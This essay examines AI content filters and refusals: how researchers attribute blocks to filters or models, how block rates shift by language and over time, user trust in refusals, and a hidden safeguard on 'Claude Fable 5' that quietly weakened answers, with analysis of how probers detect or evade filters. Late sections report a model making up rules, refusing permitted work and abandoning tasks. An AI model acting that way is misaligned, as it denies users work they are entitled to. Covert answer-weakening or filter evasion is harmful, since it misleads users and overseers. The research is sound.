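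GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page "History of abortion" in all 100 attempts and never refused to repeat a control page, "Skilled worker". For the page "Abortion", it refused explicitly 88 times and failed to repeat the text the other 12 times without an explicit refusal. GPT-4.1 wrote these refusals itself, so they are not filter blocks, but any filter whose decisions vary creates the same difficulty.

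### Telling a filter from the model

Researchers can run far more tests than one user can, but they also have to work out whether a filter or the model was responsible for a refusal. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) judged this from the form of the refusal. They analysed 156,486 responses from 14 models, mostly from 2024, to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. The requests were in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. About 3.3 per cent of the responses were refusals.

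Noels and colleagues counted an error message in place of an answer as an *error refusal*, and a refusal that came back many times in exactly the same words as a *canned refusal*. Any other refusal was a *generated refusal*, which another language model identified by comparing the response with a Wikipedia summary. They assumed that errors and canned refusals came from a filter and that generated refusals came from the model's training.

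Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did in rare cases. All the models also generated some refusals themselves. An audit that counted only error messages would have missed every refusal from most of the models.

The researchers tested the filter more directly with Gemini. They had collected the original data with its adjustable filters off, so they sent all the prompts again with the default filters on. Error messages became far more frequent. However, the study lists an experimental version of Gemini for the first run and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the second, so the model changed along with the filter. The filter is still the most likely cause because the increase was in error messages, but its exact effect is uncertain.

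The form of a refusal can also mislead people about its source. Developers could train a model to give the same stock sentence each time, and this method would attribute it to a filter. A filter that varied its messages would look like a model writing its own refusals. The automatic labels also contained mistakes. In one example, Gemini replied that there were two prominent people called Michael Collins, and the evaluating model marked this as a refusal.

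Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, their study of questions about the 2024 European and US elections. They use "active moderation" for a layer on top of the language model that stops it answering, and "passive moderation" for changes made by training the model. To find active moderation, they looked for set replies such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." For Microsoft's Copilot, they also examined the web page's code, which suggested that Microsoft had added a separate layer in May 2024. This code is stronger evidence of a filter than a repeated sentence, although it is still evidence gathered from outside the company.

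Gemini answered only 2 per cent of the election prompts, while ChatGPT blocked almost none. A user who compared the two could tell that the rules were specific to each product rather than a general limit on what language models can discuss.

Dai and colleagues avoided part of the attribution problem by testing a filter on its own, with no language model writing answers. They submitted 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's "moderation endpoint", a service for developers that scores text for harmful content. It flagged 2.4 per cent of the pages, and 81.5 per cent of the flags were for violence. One flagged text, about Joe Biden's family, described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

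These flags clearly came from the filter, but it is less certain that ChatGPT used the same filter. Earlier research suggested that the app checked prompts and answers with this endpoint, so Dai and colleagues simulated ChatGPT by combining the endpoint's results with those of the GPT models. If OpenAI used other filters in the app, as the blocked names suggest, the simulation would have missed them.

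The reasoning that some models display is another kind of evidence. In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek-R1's displayed reasoning with its final answers on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). For 12 topics there was neither reasoning nor an answer. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and an empty response for the other eight. For another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

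One way to look for filtering is to compare DeepSeek-R1's final text with the answer its reasoning seemed to be leading to. The researchers did something like this by giving the reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treating its reply as the expected answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score between the expected and final answers was above 0.5 in 11 of the 12 subject groups, but some pairs were very different. A low score does not prove that anything was removed, because a different model with a different prompt would have written somewhat different text anyway.

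Training could also have produced the 72 divergent answers, because a model can learn to reason about a protest and then write about something else without any external filter. Qiu and colleagues did not establish which explanation was right. DeepSeek has released the model itself, so researchers could test it on their own computers, away from any filter on the company's servers. Any evasive answers they still got would have to come from the model.

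Developers using Anthropic's API now have less need to guess whether a classifier caused a refusal, because the API response labels it. People who see only the finished app may still have to guess from the wording the app shows them.

### Which words made the difference?

Once researchers know that a filter exists, they can change one part of a prompt and measure the effect. Stanusch and colleagues swapped election keywords in otherwise similar prompts to Copilot, in five languages. Copilot blocked 91 per cent of the prompts with US election keywords and 71.8 per cent of those with European election keywords. The difference was much larger in Dutch, where it blocked 74 per cent and 39 per cent respectively.

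The language of the question mattered even more. In a separate test, the researchers asked Copilot 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. It blocked 93 per cent of questions about the European election in English and 23 per cent in Greek. For the US election, the figures ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German. An English speaker would have concluded that Copilot did not discuss elections, and a Greek speaker that it usually did, but neither conclusion held across languages.

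Two attempts per question reveal little about any single question. The average percentages are more reliable because each comes from about 100 attempts. They don't show why the languages differed, since a translation changes the words and often their order. The number of speakers alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Copilot blocked more in Polish than in German.

Users may also try to learn the rule from the reason the chatbot gives for refusing. Dai and colleagues found good reason to doubt these explanations. In their study, nearly 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave this reason for the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", which was among the longest 3 per cent of pages, but it had repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

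The researchers then cut the rejected texts to 19,000 characters and tried again. Some requests succeeded, but GPT-4.1 refused others again and still gave length as the reason. Length may have been part of the cause, but in those cases a user who believed the explanation would have shortened the text for nothing.

### Rules that change during the investigation

A correct conclusion can also go out of date. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues again asked Copilot 50 questions about the European election. The share of questions it blocked had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish. They found the change by chance and had little information about why Microsoft had made it. A user who had learned in the summer that Copilot would not discuss the election might never have tried again, and so would have missed the change.

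Dai and colleagues designed their study to catch such changes. They gave the language models the same Wikipedia pages every two weeks during the summer of 2025, and gave them to the moderation endpoint every week. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel-related pages rose from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase, so a change in the endpoint did not cause the rise. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had retrained GPT-4.1, changed its instructions or done something else.

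The researchers noted that the rise coincided with news about the war in Gaza, and suggested that outside pressure might have played a part. Similarly, GPT-5's refusals on abortion pages rose from zero to 20 per cent in the week when Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. That increase came from just two pages, and OpenAI announced no change of policy. The researchers rightly present the link with Texas as speculation because, as with the theories about David Mayer, they have a plausible motive but no evidence that the company acted on it.

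The 100 repeated requests strengthen the case that GPT-4.1 was refusing abortion pages at the time. They are weaker evidence of a recent change, because there was no similar set of repeats from before the increase. But a page refused 75 per cent of the time would rarely get through several earlier rounds by luck.

Filters for newer models change quickly too. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the informal exam-question test, opens with a warning that Anthropic can adjust the classifier without changing the model, so its results describe only one point in time. According to Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, when Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Advice from June about which coding requests to avoid may therefore describe a filter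 that Anthropic has since replaced.

### Who benefits from probing?

Outside tests have led companies both to loosen and to tighten restrictions on their systems. OpenAI admitted a mistake and removed its block on the name "David Mayer" after the name drew public attention. In the Netherlands, the television programme Nieuwsuur and its research partners showed in 2024 that chatbots would help write election propaganda, using prompts that included requests for ways to discourage people from voting. Microsoft promised safeguards for Copilot, but later tests by Stanusch and colleagues showed that these worked unevenly across languages. Without such tests, a Greek voter would have had no way to know that English speakers were getting more protection or, depending on one's view, more censorship.

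Probing can also help people misuse a system, because learning a filter's limits gives them a better idea of where to try. A known trigger can be a problem even if nobody evades the filter. According to Entrepreneur, Ars Technica suggested that the blocked names gave attackers new ways to interfere with ChatGPT. Hyrax reports that after Anthropic decided to stop hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards, it said that hidden safeguards are harder to probe but acknowledged that it had made the wrong trade-off.

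An auditor who wants to know the rule needs many attempts and a comparison, because one answer may get past the filter by chance and proves almost nothing, whereas someone who only wants a forbidden answer needs to get past the filter once, for whatever reason. Keeping the rules vague may therefore frustrate honest users more than determined attackers, although knowing a weakness in detail would still save an attacker time.

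Auditors can reduce the risk by looking for wrongly blocked text in harmless material, such as biographies, Wikipedia pages and school exam questions. Researchers can publish block rates by subject and language, and report specific weaknesses to the company privately. Harmless material can show that a filter blocks too much, but only tests with harmful requests can show whether it blocks what it should.

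## What does the mismatch do to users' trust?

When the answer about potassium stops after 90 words, the patient could lose trust in the answer, in the assistant that wrote it, or in the company behind the app. A block can damage trust in one of these without affecting trust in the others. Researchers have mostly measured related outcomes, such as people's satisfaction with a refusal or their willingness to use the chatbot again. Nearly all their evidence concerns refusals in the chatbot's own voice.

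### Trust in the answer, the model and the provider

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) defines trust in an answer as the belief that its content is credible and factually correct, so the patient could trust all 90 words and still be angry that the answer stopped there. In the paper's user study, people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions.

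Trust in the model is broader and includes expecting it to be competent and to keep helping from one conversation to the next. Trust in the provider depends on whether the company has reasonable rules and is honest about applying them. The pharmacy's customers have two companies to trust, the pharmacy and the model's developer.

A dispute over GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a devoted following, suggests that people can trust a model while distrusting its provider. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026. Between those dates, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

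For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model. The most common theme overall was how OpenAI handled the dispute and how that affected trust in the company, which appeared in 15 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify.

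People who post under such a hashtag already like the model, and the accounts in the collection averaged about ten posts each. A language model classified the posts, using categories that combine trust with related feelings. Only about 8 per cent of the posts were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes, so the posts don't show that rerouting caused the distrust.

It is often unclear what a user has stopped trusting. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, includes the complaint "I pick the model I want and it ignores me". Here "it" could be the model, the software that switches models, or OpenAI.

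Some users do distinguish the model from the filter. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six people who used chatbots for mental health support. One described blunt refusals as "clearly different from the main system" and "corporate". Another felt "kind of betrayed" by a refusal despite knowing it came from a machine with safety rules. A third began to worry about privacy because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. None of them could have known for certain whether the model or a filter had refused.

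### How people rate refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on reactions to refusals. Each of the 480 participants, recruited in the United States, used four chatbots covering different risks: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two neutral questions, and the researchers gave them a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work as a medical student with an assignment, or as the writer of a speech claiming that vaccines are harmful.

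GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, using five strategies:

- *Full compliance* answers the question completely.
- A *direct refusal* only declines, as in "I can't answer that."
- An *explained refusal* declines and gives a reason.
- *Redirection* declines but offers related information.
- *Partial compliance* gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is holding anything back.

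For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests and used one of the other four strategies on each malicious one. For the rest, they did the reverse. Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one reply of each other type. There were 3,840 ratings in total. The table shows how much each type changed the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

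| Reply | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Explained refusal | +2.31 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | +2.27 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Direct refusals did worst on all three measures, and on helpfulness, satisfaction, ethical appropriateness and how disturbed people felt. Partial compliance did best of the four, raising frustration by 61 per cent less than direct refusals did and reducing willingness to return by 59 per cent less.

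Compared with a direct refusal, a refusal that gave a reason removed 58 per cent of the loss in perceived transparency but only 19 per cent of the added frustration. Explaining a block to the patient may therefore be right even if it does little to reduce their frustration.

*As an AI language model I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Here too, people generally found brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or suggested an alternative.

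In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Ordinary replies won 36 per cent of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16 per cent and refusals on ethical grounds 8 per cent. The ordinary replies' share is below half because voters could also declare a tie. Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of the time against ordinary replies.

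### Expectations and their limits as an explanation

Zheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of the ratings was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations. On its own, this match accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, 68 per cent in helpfulness and 61 per cent in willingness to use the chatbot again. It accounted for less of the variation in frustration (39 per cent) and transparency (35 per cent), and for only 9 per cent in how disturbed people felt. The motive the researchers had assigned explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in any rating.

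These percentages overlap with those for other predictors, so they can't be added up. They also come from ratings that the same person gave at the same moment. Someone who disliked a reply might have marked it down on every question, including whether it fitted their expectations about what information "should be shared". A low score on that question could reflect disapproval as easily as surprise.

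The researchers did not ask participants directly about trust. Willingness to use the chatbot again is the closest measure, but people keep using services they distrust if they have no good alternative. The participants were also role-playing, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. Participants imagining a medical student's assignment had less at stake than a patient with a worrying test result would have.

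The ratings are also a poor guide to what a chatbot should do, because participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. The type of reply explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the response, while the motive explained almost none.

### When a well-liked reply conceals a restriction

Partial compliance can hide a restriction from users, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants them to know about it. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply and describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance". If the pharmacy's assistant used it, the patient might read that high potassium has several causes and that its effects vary from person to person. The patient might be fairly satisfied with this and never learn that the assistant had left out when to call a doctor. A patient who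 got an open refusal would at least know to ask a pharmacist.

Participants rated these vague replies about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. The two scored 0.94 and 1.10 points below full answers, too close to rank one above the other. Participants did notice that something was missing, since they rated the vague replies 1.34 points below full answers for how far the chatbot had complied, compared with 4.18 points below for direct refusals.

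Participants rated the vague reply 0.55 points more transparent than the explained refusal when the motive was harmless, but 0.22 points less transparent when it was malicious. This is possibly because general information is often enough for a harmless purpose, so people had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was withholding anything. If so, vague replies would be hardest to detect for people like the patient, whose requests the policy was meant to allow.

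Repeated use may change how people feel about vague replies. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, can feel gentler to newcomers. For regular users, she said, they are "camouflaged" and spoil the voice of the assistant they rely on. She preferred hard refusals because she could tell when she had been refused and knew that something she wrote had triggered it. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment each saw only one vague reply, so they had no chance to learn the pattern.

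Pasch's results suggest that companies may also be tempted to present safety blocks as technical faults. If users punish technical refusals less than ethical ones, doing so might earn a company better ratings. But it would mislead users about the reason for the block, and they might keep retrying a request that the filter will never allow.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they tested rarely used partial compliance. Six reward models, which developers use in training to score candidate replies, often ranked it lowest. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want. This gap may also have protected users from answers that hide their limits.

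An assistant could answer part of a request and say what it is leaving out. For example, it could explain what high potassium does to the heart and add that it can't discuss supplement quantities. None of the five strategies quite covers this. Redirection comes close, but it declines the original request and offers something related, whereas this reply would answer most of the request. The experiment therefore can't show whether people liked partial compliance because it gave them some information or because it didn't openly refuse.

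### From a refusal to an answer that stops

No published experiment seems to have measured users' trust after a chatbot's answer was cut off, erased or rerouted, at least among recent preprints. Complaints about erased answers, like those from writers on Google AI Studio, show that some people mind a great deal, but not how much trust they lost or whether a refusal at the start would have bothered them less.

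Any prediction has to come from more general ideas about expectations. Pasch draws on a theory from communication research in which people's reaction to a broken expectation depends on how surprising it is and what it suggests about the other party's intentions. A patient who reads "Sure, I can explain that" has good reason to expect an answer. If the assistant then stops, that is more surprising than if it had declined at once, and it could suggest that the assistant changed its mind about the patient.

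Zheng and colleagues' results also give a reason to expect a milder reaction. People much preferred a reply with some useful information to one with none, and a patient whose answer stops after 90 words has already read about false high readings and the heartbeat. Whether this information makes up for the broken promise is unknown. An erased answer is probably worse than one that stops, because the patient is just as disappointed and also loses the information.

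The effect of fallback on trust is harder to predict because the patient still gets a complete answer, though from another model. Someone who only wants to understand a test result may not care which model wrote the answer, but someone who chose a particular model, or pays for it, may feel cheated even if the answer is good.

Reactions may also soften with time. Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people, including 21 mental health professionals, who rated the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, which is close to neutral. Participants were judging written scenarios, so the long-term figure is a prediction. But one interviewee recalled being angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help, then later thinking it had done the right thing.

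### The moral tone of refusals

Users may interpret a filter block in light of other refusals they have seen, in which models often judge the request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. The models complied fully or partly in 21 per cent of cases and wrote a response that did not fulfil the request in 77 per cent.

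In the remaining 2 per cent (about 64 cases), the request ended in an error showing that a safety filter had blocked it. Li and colleagues call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", because none of it is in the model's voice. They did not analyse these cases further, so their findings on wording apply only to refusals that the models wrote.

Of those refusals, 70 per cent included an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, and 23 per cent included no reason. Only 6 per cent mentioned the company's rules or the model's guidelines. A user who has mostly seen refusals on ethical grounds has little reason to see a refusal as a company's decision, and may take a filter's error message as another judgement on the request.

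Early 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while early 2026 models apologised in 4 per cent or fewer. Across all the models, about 39 per cent of refusals included some useful alternative, which a bare filter error can't provide.

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that an apology doesn't necessarily make a refusal less moralising. The chatbots she analysed began their refusals with an apology but then told users what was "important" and what was "not appropriate". An apology in a canned message would therefore help little if the next sentence called the patient's question inappropriate.

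Moral language may be justified when someone asks how to injure another person. Pasch found that people rated refusals more favourably when the request was highly sensitive, for instance because it involved illegal content. But when a filter blocks a harmless request by mistake, giving a moral reason would mean accusing someone who had done nothing wrong. Even a brief refusal can feel like an accusation. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said she felt shame when a chatbot told her "I can't talk about that".

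Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, and say they did not test whether different refusals affect trust or shame. Some users might find a plain error message less insulting than a lecture, because an error doesn't appear to judge them.

### When lower trust is warranted

A loss of trust can be reasonable. If an assistant often fails to finish answers about medicine, people who need those answers are better off knowing it. The loss becomes a problem when they distrust the wrong thing, or when their trust falls too much or too little.

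Suppose the patient starts out 90 per cent sure that the app blocks only 1 in 100 medical questions, and allows a 10 per cent chance that it blocks 40 in 100. The filter then blocks the question about potassium. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the app blocks often becomes:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.82

After the block, the patient should expect the next medical question to have about a 33 per cent chance of failing, up from 5 per cent. One bad experience can therefore justify a large loss of confidence that the app will answer medical questions, but it gives the patient much less reason to doubt that the app can help with a letter to a landlord.

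The block is poor evidence that the 90 words are false, because an accurate passage about the heartbeat can score as high as an inaccurate one. The patient should still be careful with the fragment, because the missing part might have contained a warning or an exception.

Factual errors give people a better reason to doubt a model's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements that models present as fact, 31 per cent of participants reported a significant loss of trust after encountering them, 20 per cent a minor loss and 49 per cent no change. Many relied on a chatbot for small matters but not for important ones. The patient could reasonably do the same after a block, using the app for general explanations and calling the pharmacy about anything urgent.

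If the model then gives a false reason for the block, the patient should put less trust in its statements about its own system, but the mistake is weak evidence about its knowledge of potassium.

Trust in the provider depends largely on how it handles the block. Any filter makes some mistakes, so a single block on a harmless question is weak evidence that the company is careless. Frequent blocks on questions that the company says it allows are stronger evidence. A canned message that gives the wrong cause is also stronger evidence, as is a hidden safeguard like those that led to the backlash over Fable 5, because these affect whether users can believe what the company tells them. Blocking a request that really was dangerous might even be a reason to trust the provider more.

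A visible filter can also make people trust answers too much. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that warns users about risks in chatbot answers. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants described more caution, closer scrutiny or lower trust in chats without the extension. But five participants' trust ratings went up, and four of them linked the rise to the extension's reassurance or to answers it had not flagged. A patient who knows that the pharmacy filters its answers might similarly take an unblocked answer as verified, although a filter for dangerous biology would not catch a wrong figure for normal potassium.

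## What should users be told when a filter intervenes?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one group of safeguards that gave users no notice. The company abandoned the practice within two days, after a dispute whose arguments are relevant to any filter.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it published a *system card*, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The model's filters for biology and cybersecurity blocked requests openly. But Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the card about "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models, where Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

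Anthropic would make Fable 5's help less effective rather than fall back to another model. The methods it named were changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (patterns of numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and doing light extra training that alters only a small part of the model. The user would get a complete answer under Fable 5's name, with no sign that Anthropic had weakened it.

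Mowshowitz quotes the end of the passage, where Anthropic wrote that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." This could be only partly true for someone asking about the targeted work, because the safeguard was meant to make Claude's help less useful.

The examples in the passage were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), the distributed computing that training runs on, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic feared that Claude would speed up other developers whose systems might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the companies it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to ignore those terms.

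Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. A few customers would therefore probably feel the effect strongly, even though the overall share is small. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average amount, they would account for 0.1 per cent of traffic and the safeguard would weaken 30 per cent of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken 3 per cent.

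Researchers began to object within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the backlash to the paragraph in the 319-page card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead attributes it to researchers noticing that Fable 5 was quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Goldman's account is more convincing because that paragraph ruled out such rerouting. If it is right, people learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's disclosure, not by recognising a weakened answer.

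Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

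On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers using the API would receive a reason. This answered the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, considered the restriction legitimate but the concealment a serious mistake.

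Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Its changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the card no longer includes the original passage, which is now available mainly in quotations.

The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards made Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, fail repeatedly at reasoning and show what looked like distress. Anthropic says the version it launched caused no increase in either. It also reports that Mythos 5 preferred visible safeguards to hidden ones when interviewers explained both, but a model's self-report is weak support for either policy.

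### Why hiding a safeguard could make it narrower

Anthropic explained its original choice in the statement announcing the change. It argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

An invented example shows how hiding blocks from users can let a developer keep a filter narrow. An engineer at a rival company writes 100 versions of a forbidden request, and the filter misses five of them. If every block produces a notice, the engineer can try the versions in random order and find one that works after about 17 attempts, on average. A developer who expects this has to widen the filter to catch the remaining five, which also blocks more harmless requests. If blocks produce no notice, all 100 versions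 return a plausible answer and the engineer doesn't know which five to rely on, so the developer can keep the filter narrow.

The engineer could still test the answers. Suppose that code from a full-strength answer works 70 per cent of the time and code from a weakened answer 50 per cent. The number of tasks needed to tell two versions of the request apart is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90 for each version

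The conventional values 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The engineer needs about 180 tests to learn what a notice would have shown at once.

Anthropic's argument is therefore sound for casual probing but weaker for the companies that the safeguard was meant to slow down. A company that trains frontier models has automated tests, specialist staff and other models for comparison, so it could run 180 tests. A student whose harmless request the filter caught by mistake probably could not, and would have little reason to.

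The same companies could also read in the system card, on the first day, that Fable 5's advice on pretraining might be unreliable. Any that planned forbidden work could then use another model. That would have served Anthropic's purpose, but a visible block would have served it too.

### What users cannot do about a weakened answer

After a visible block, a user can reword the request, try another tool or complain to the company. Someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer has no reason to do any of these things, and may rely on the answer.

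A hidden mistake can therefore do much more harm than a visible one. Suppose a visible filter wrongly blocks 100 requests and each block wastes ten minutes, for a total of about 17 hours. If a hidden filter wrongly weakens only ten answers, but each one leads to two days of wasted work, users lose 160 working hours. The hidden filter wastes more than nine times as much time with a tenth of the false positives. These figures are invented, but they show why a low false positive rate is not enough to justify a hidden safeguard.

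Hiding a safeguard also removes one of the ways to find its mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests because the reports help it narrow its filters. Users can't report blocks they don't know about, so the company would have to find the errors in its own data. Outsiders would have no practical way to check the claim of "very few false positives".

Users are not good at noticing an intervention on their own. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people rated deliberately vague replies about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A weakened answer about training code might be even harder to recognise, since it could be detailed, confidently worded and slightly wrong.

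Later events suggest that Anthropic could have made the safeguard visible without a lasting rise in false positives. Its spokesperson had warned in June that users might see more of them while the company refined the new classifiers. By September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories in which it measured few false positives. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40 per cent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. These measurements, all Anthropic's own, support its claim that visible safeguards take time to get right, but also suggest that the work needed only months.

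### Suspicion that outlasts the safeguard

Users suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening its models long before Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that in the autumn of 2025, some users attributed Claude's poor code to deliberate throttling. Anthropic blamed unrelated bugs and said it never intentionally lowered quality because of demand "or other factors". The hidden safeguard made such assurances harder to accept, because the company had now announced that it would deliberately make some answers worse.

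The accusation returned in November 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic responded that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is able and allowed to do. He also called the hidden safeguards of June a mistake.

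In Anthropic's own tests of open-ended research, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of the medium-difficulty sessions. In the company's repeated programming tests, the model left achievable work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of the medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. These results fit Arbus's explanation better than they fit sabotage, especially since changing the instructions reduced the early stops. But a user who sees only an abandoned task can't tell which explanation is right.

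iXBT also reports a change that makes the question of notice harder. Anthropic said it had altered the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back particular abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. It said this should not affect ordinary programming or traditional machine learning research. When training has limited an ability, no filter acts on the request, so the software has no event to report. Users can learn of the limit only from a general description like the one Anthropic published.

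### Levels of disclosure

Between saying nothing and explaining everything, a developer can disclose several kinds of information, separately or together.

| What the user receives | What the user can do with it | What it reveals to someone probing |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing, without a reason to compare the answer with another source | Little, unless they can measure the quality of answers |
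| Generic notice, such as "An automated filter stopped this answer" | Treat the text as incomplete and look elsewhere | Whether each attempt got through |
| Policy category, such as "biology" | Look for material on that subject in the question or attached files | Which classifier they have to get past |
| Specific reason, such as "page seven describes a toxicology test" | Remove the cause, or explain why it is harmless | Which passage to disguise |
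| Name of the model that answered | Judge how far to rely on the answer, or switch back | Whether the request triggered a fallback |
| Route of appeal | Get a mistake corrected, or obtain wider access | Little about the filter, but approved accounts become worth stealing or faking |

An attacker gains most from the generic notice, because it shows whether an attempt worked. If a developer already shows this notice, adding the filter's category weakens security relatively little. The category can help an honest user a great deal, because a patient who learns that a biology filter blocked the answer has a reason to check the hospital report they uploaded.

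The name of the answering model can reveal the category by itself. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers, and when it blocks one about biology, Opus 5 does. Withholding the category would then hide it from users who don't know the routing, but from very few attackers.

A specific reason is more dangerous to disclose and may also be hard to produce. Many classifiers return only a score, so another model would have to write the explanation and might get it wrong. The explanation Anthropic sends to developers is closer to a category written as a sentence than to a specific reason, so a patient who read it could not tell whether the question or page seven of the report caused the block.

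Anthropic calls the labelled model switches in its own apps "transparent". That is a fair description of the switches themselves, but users still don't learn which part of the conversation caused a switch.

Developers can also make probing expensive instead of hiding the result. Anthropic says it charges for some early refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refused requests also count towards a customer's usage limits, and the company considers "account trust signals" when refining its classifiers. The charges add up for an attacker who sends thousands of variations. But honest users also pay when the filter makes a mistake, so whether the charge is fair depends on the false positive rate, which only Anthropic can measure.

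### How far can a user appeal?

Anyone can use Anthropic's "Send feedback" button to report a block. The company says these reports help it improve the filters, but it doesn't promise to review an individual block or reply to the person who reported it.

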